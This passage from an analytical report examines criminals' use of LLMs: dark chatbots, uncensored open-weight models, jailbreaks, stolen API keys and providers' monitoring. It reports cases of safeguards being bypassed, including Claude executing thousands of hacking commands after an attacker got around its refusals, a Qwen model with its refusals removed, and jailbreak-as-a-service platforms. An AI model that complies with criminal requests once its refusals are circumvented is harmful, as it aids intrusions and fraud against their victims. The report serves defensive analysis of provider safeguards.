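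This evidence is partly consistent with Check Point Research's view of the market for dark LLMs. If criminals can run a suitable model themselves, they have less reason to pay for a branded chatbot. Sales would then fall even as the threat grew, so the decline would not be reassuring.

The main disagreement is over self-hosting, which Check Point Research considered more an aspiration than a practical option. ReliaQuest's findings fall somewhere in between. Its analysts saw a lasting shift towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen and Dolphin, with forum threads devoted to ranking them. Users accepted weaker performance in return for privacy, predictable answers and freedom from bans. That makes sense for producing a thousand scam messages, but not for developing a working exploit. Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating these tasks as the same.

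Flashpoint's stronger claim, that private criminal models are already capable at the harder tasks, remains unproven. It published no tests, named no such model and described no attack that had used one. Secret models would leave little public evidence, but the lack of evidence is also consistent with there being no such models. The 22 million posts do not prove the claim either, because Flashpoint itself noted heavy spamming on the channels it monitors. Automated searches can also return much that is outside a study's scope. Dupont and colleagues' search for discussions of malicious AI returned 12,707 results, of which they kept 163 after removing irrelevant ones and setting aside subjects such as sexual deepfakes and cryptocurrency trading.

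### Commercial interest

Nearly all the companies cited here make money from fear of cyberattacks. Hughes and colleagues consider security companies' reports far from objective because the companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The incentive is easy to see in Flashpoint's report, which warns of criminals hidden from ordinary security feeds and then recommends the kind of underground intelligence Flashpoint sells. Simonovich's article ends with a list of his employer's products.

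Check Point Research earns extra trust when it plays down dark LLMs. Sophos deserves the same trust when it reports scepticism on forums, as does ReliaQuest when it reports fading interest. Unflattering details in alarming reports also deserve it, such as Unit 42's admission that the ransomware script was rudimentary.

Check Point gave up little by playing down dark LLMs, though, because the summary of Check Point Research's July 2026 report leads with the more frightening claim that AI now runs live attacks. The unit's judgement of dark LLMs is credible mainly because other people's tests and forum studies support it.

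University researchers have no security product to sell, but they are not wholly detached either. Dupont and colleagues got their data from Flare Systems, a threat-intelligence company that employs one of the three researchers. They also cite an exaggerated report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

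## What do the findings imply for model providers' safety measures?

Finkelstein's published advice is for organisations that use AI, not for the companies that make the models. In the July 2026 statement about the disappearing expertise barrier, Finkelstein said the organisations that stay ahead will govern how AI is used, secure the AI systems they depend on, and "defend at machine speed rather than human speed". Check Point follows the statement with products for each of these purposes.

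The recommendations at the end of Check Point Research's 2026 report are for customers too. Fred Streefland, a Check Point executive, wrote them for chief information security officers, advising them to recheck their defences and fix vulnerabilities faster. Sergey Shykevich, the company's director of threat intelligence, also addressed corporate security leaders in Check Point's release about the September digest.

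The unit has reported software flaws to model providers that put legitimate users of their tools at risk. These include a way to leak data from ChatGPT, which OpenAI fixed in February 2026, and two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that now have patches. But neither Finkelstein's statement nor Streefland's chapter advises providers on how to stop criminals from using their models, so any lesson for providers is an inference from the unit's findings.

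The findings most directly suggest that providers should worry more about their own products than about dark LLMs. The unit ranked commercial models as the most common route for attackers, and VoidLink, malware for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, shows what a skilled user can get from one. It has more than 30 add-on modules. The researchers first took it for several months' work by a team, but in Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) they traced it to what was probably a single developer using TRAE SOLO, ByteDance's paid coding tool. The earliest planning documents, dated 27 November 2025, belong to a plan for three teams that eventually covered 30 weeks. By 4 December the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

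When the researchers repeated some of the work with the ordinary version of the same tool, it produced similar code. Any safeguards in place did not prevent this. They may have been ByteDance's or another company's, since the tool can run on different models.

By contrast, when Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, the model wrote a ransomware script that Unit 42's analysts called rudimentary. The comparison is not quite fair, because Unit 42 asked for a small script, while VoidLink's developer contributed expertise, a little existing code and a week of supervision. The researchers' article also describes how the developer built VoidLink, not an attack that used it. Still, a dark LLM would have been a strange choice for this developer.

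### Refusals and bans

Safeguards do seem to make misuse harder and more expensive. In early 2026, forum users told others that easy Claude jailbreaks had gone and complained that Reddit communities devoted to them had been shut down. In July, Check Point Research wrote that AI companies were patching simple jailbreaks and banning abused accounts "almost immediately". ReliaQuest saw sellers ask hundreds of dollars for accounts with looser limits, which would make little sense if ordinary accounts did everything that criminals wanted.

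But determined attackers still get through. The unit also cited a jailbreak that works more than 90% of the time against several leading AI tools, and a forum user in Check Point Research's May digest thought the restrictions on commercial models were easy to remove. During the break-ins at Mexican government agencies, Claude at first refused requests that it correctly identified as hacking, but the attacker got around the refusals and Claude executed 5,317 commands across 34 sessions. Bypasses in general now last longer, so one success can save an attacker from repeating the effort. The unit did not measure how much time or money criminals lost because of safeguards, or how many gave up.

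Some criminals look for a more permissive provider instead. In Check Point Research's early 2026 digest, forum users recommended companies they considered less restrictive and compared experiences of account bans on several platforms.

The July report's main example is The Gentlemen, which lets partners use its ransomware in return for 10% of each ransom. It listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, more than any public rival but one. In May its administrator admitted that an internal database had leaked, and the unit obtained some of the group's chats. By July the unit had concluded that the group's real question was which commercial tool had the weakest guardrails.

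The chats support that conclusion only weakly. Check Point Research's original analysis, *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), reports that the administrator considered DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and "Emi" (probably Baidu's Ernie) the most effective models for his purposes, particularly coding and technical questions. Permissiveness may have mattered to him, since a model that keeps refusing is not very effective, but the analysis does not quote him as choosing on that basis.

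The boast about "zero refusals" came from another member and concerned a different kind of product. *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, draws on the same leak and identifies the model as a version of Qwen 3.5 altered to remove its refusals. Qwen 3.5 is open-weight, so this was not a commercial service with weak safeguards.

The forum posts are therefore better evidence than The Gentlemen that criminals shop around for models. If this is common, a strict provider protects its own models but reduces crime only to the extent that the other models available to criminals are less useful to them. Providers would then have a reason to agree on minimum standards and to warn each other about customers they have banned.

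### Stolen accounts

Banning an account does little to stop someone who is using another person's account. LLMjacking is the theft and resale of access to other people's LLM accounts. Thieves often take an API key, a string of characters that lets software use an account without a normal login. Anyone with the key can send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. If the provider closes the account, the legitimate customer loses the service, but the thief can move on to another key.

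The Bissa Scanner operation collected keys in bulk. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes the contents of its operator's server, which investigators found exposed on the internet. The software could scan millions of websites for a known flaw, and its logs recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. It then searched the victims' systems for passwords and keys. The operator's online archive contained more than 30,000 distinct file names from 10 to 21 April 2026 alone. AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials, which also included keys for cloud, payment and messaging services.

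Check Point Research's July summary of the case is less careful. It said the campaign had stolen AI login details from more than 30,000 files, but that figure covers all the stolen files, including some that may have held no AI keys. It also suggested that the files had been left online by accident, whereas the investigators described a campaign of break-ins. It then said that stolen logins feed a resale market, but The DFIR Report shows the operator testing which credentials worked and does not show him selling any.

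*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives better evidence of resale. It describes a campaign that found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them through a commercial marketplace. Cohen and Fogel's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. These were attacks on decoys, so the count is weak evidence of how many people were buying access.

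The thefts continued through the summer. According to Check Point's release, the unit reported in the September digest that one attacker had collected nearly 3,000 API keys and other AI account credentials in seven weeks from exposed files on more than 1,700 machines.

Thieves ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days with one stolen Gemini key. Attackers who stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). These sums show how much access the thieves obtained, but not whether they used it for further crimes.

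Account security therefore looks like part of model safety, although the unit did not put it that way. The DFIR Report advises organisations to use short-lived keys with narrow permissions. Providers could make both the default, add spending limits, and warn customers when their usage suddenly changes. They also need to secure their own software, since one of the Claude Code flaws could have exposed customers' API keys.

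These measures would not prevent most key thefts, because keys often leak from customers' own systems. However, a stolen key does not turn off a model's refusals, so a thief who wants help with an openly criminal request still needs a jailbreak.

Bissa Scanner's operator apparently did not need a jailbreak. He used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, fix problems and improve its data collection, and Check Point Research noted that investigators had documented no jailbreaking. Much of this work would look like ordinary software maintenance, so it is hard for a provider to refuse it without also refusing honest programmers.

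### Products built on other companies' models

In May, Check Point Research explained how EvilTokens, the phishing platform with a built-in jailbreak, worked. Its fake login pages gave customers access to victims' email accounts. Two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, hosted by the company Groq (no relation to the Grok model), then picked out payment details from up to 5,000 stolen emails and drafted a fraudulent message in the victim's style. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated emails for criminals who could not read the victim's language.

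EvilTokens offers jailbreak-as-a-service without a chatbot. A dark LLM's customers have to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer, but EvilTokens gives its customers a nearly complete fraud. That may be why products like EvilTokens have done better than criminal chatbots. In July the unit described a category of these products, including Bluekit, which builds fake login pages for more than 40 platforms, and ATHR, which sells automated voice calls for stealing passwords.

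EvilTokens' developers, like the sellers who put the WormGPT name on Grok and Mixtral, depended on companies that could cut off their access. Llama is free to download, but Groq can see what passes through its servers and close an account. Companies that host open-weight models therefore need to watch for abuse as much as the models' developers do.

The unit thought that EvilTokens' developers had kept the riskiest writing on Groq because OpenAI monitored its models more closely, though the developers may have had other reasons, such as price. If the unit is right, monitoring influences which providers criminals use, but it also leaves each provider seeing only part of the operation, and a company that sees only translation requests has little reason for suspicion.

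Providers would have to examine what a business customer's product does, not just its individual requests. Even then, they might not recognize a criminal product, because a legitimate email assistant also reads a lot of private mail and imitates its user's style. EvilTokens stayed online after the security company Sekoia exposed it, and announced more AI features in April 2026. The unit does not say whether Groq or OpenAI closed any accounts, so it is unclear how much difference closing them would have made.

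### What providers can see

Finkelstein came closest to commenting on providers' safety measures in the signed introduction to the 2026 report. In most of the cases the unit had studied, Finkelstein wrote, the attacker's mistakes or "monitoring by the AI provider" revealed AI's role, rather than anything the victim had put in place.

More of the unit's main cases came to light through attackers' mistakes than through providers' monitoring. VoidLink's developer and Bissa Scanner's operator left servers exposed. Researchers reconstructed the Mexican break-ins from material on the attacker's servers, and The Gentlemen's chats leaked.

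Anthropic's monitoring uncovered GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025 and linked to China. Anthropic said Claude Code had done 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The company published no technical traces that others could check, and some independent researchers disputed its account.

Other providers have also described the misuse they catch. According to Check Point Research, OpenAI took down an operation called ScopeCreep in mid-2025, in which a Russian-speaking user wrote and debugged Windows malware with ChatGPT. Google has documented criminals and state-backed groups using Gemini to research targets, write bait messages and build tools. Anthropic's analysis of misuse found attackers relying on AI less to break in and more for the work after a break-in.

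These disclosures are valuable because providers can see abuse that nobody else can. The unit found nothing in VoidLink's finished code that showed the use of AI, so the companies behind the coding tool and its model were the only outsiders who could have noticed it during development. But a provider can report only the abuse it detects. Readers can't tell from its count of banned accounts how much abuse it missed, or how many banned users came back with new or stolen accounts.

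The September digest describes two attacks that a provider may have been able to see. In one, a person started the attack and an AI model carried out the whole extortion, which the unit called the first example of "agentic ransomware". In the other, a ransomware group's partner used an AI coding assistant against at least six organisations. Check Point's release does not name the models, so it is unclear whether any provider had a chance to notice the attacks.

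In July 2026 Check Point Research still held that most attackers preferred mainstream models to self-hosted ones, but some of its evidence was old. The forum users in its early 2026 digest were installing models first released in 2023, and the RAPTOR evaluation used GPT-4 as one of its commercial examples. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls both frontier and open-weight models "useful enough for engineering delegation", meaning that people can give them real software work. This suggests that the gap between them is now smaller in practice, but neither Sophos nor Check Point Research measured how late-2026 open-weight models compare with commercial ones on criminal tasks.

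The Gentlemen may have been closer to self-hosting than the unit's word "theoretical" suggests. KELA found that one member proposed renting graphics processors and using Qwen 3.5 to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though he admitted he had no idea how to do it. But Check Point Research reported that another member already had a powerful machine for guessing passwords. The group therefore seems to have lacked knowledge more than equipment, and knowledge is easier to acquire, especially with help from an AI model.

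Open-weight models are probably already good enough for sorting stolen files and writing scam emails. Once they can handle the kind of work VoidLink's developer did with a commercial tool, criminals will be able to do that work too without facing bans or monitoring. Companies that publish open-weight models have to test their safety before release, because they cannot recall a model, and the altered Qwen shows that other people can remove a model's refusals afterwards. As models outside their control improve, commercial providers' strict safeguards will do less to hold criminals back.
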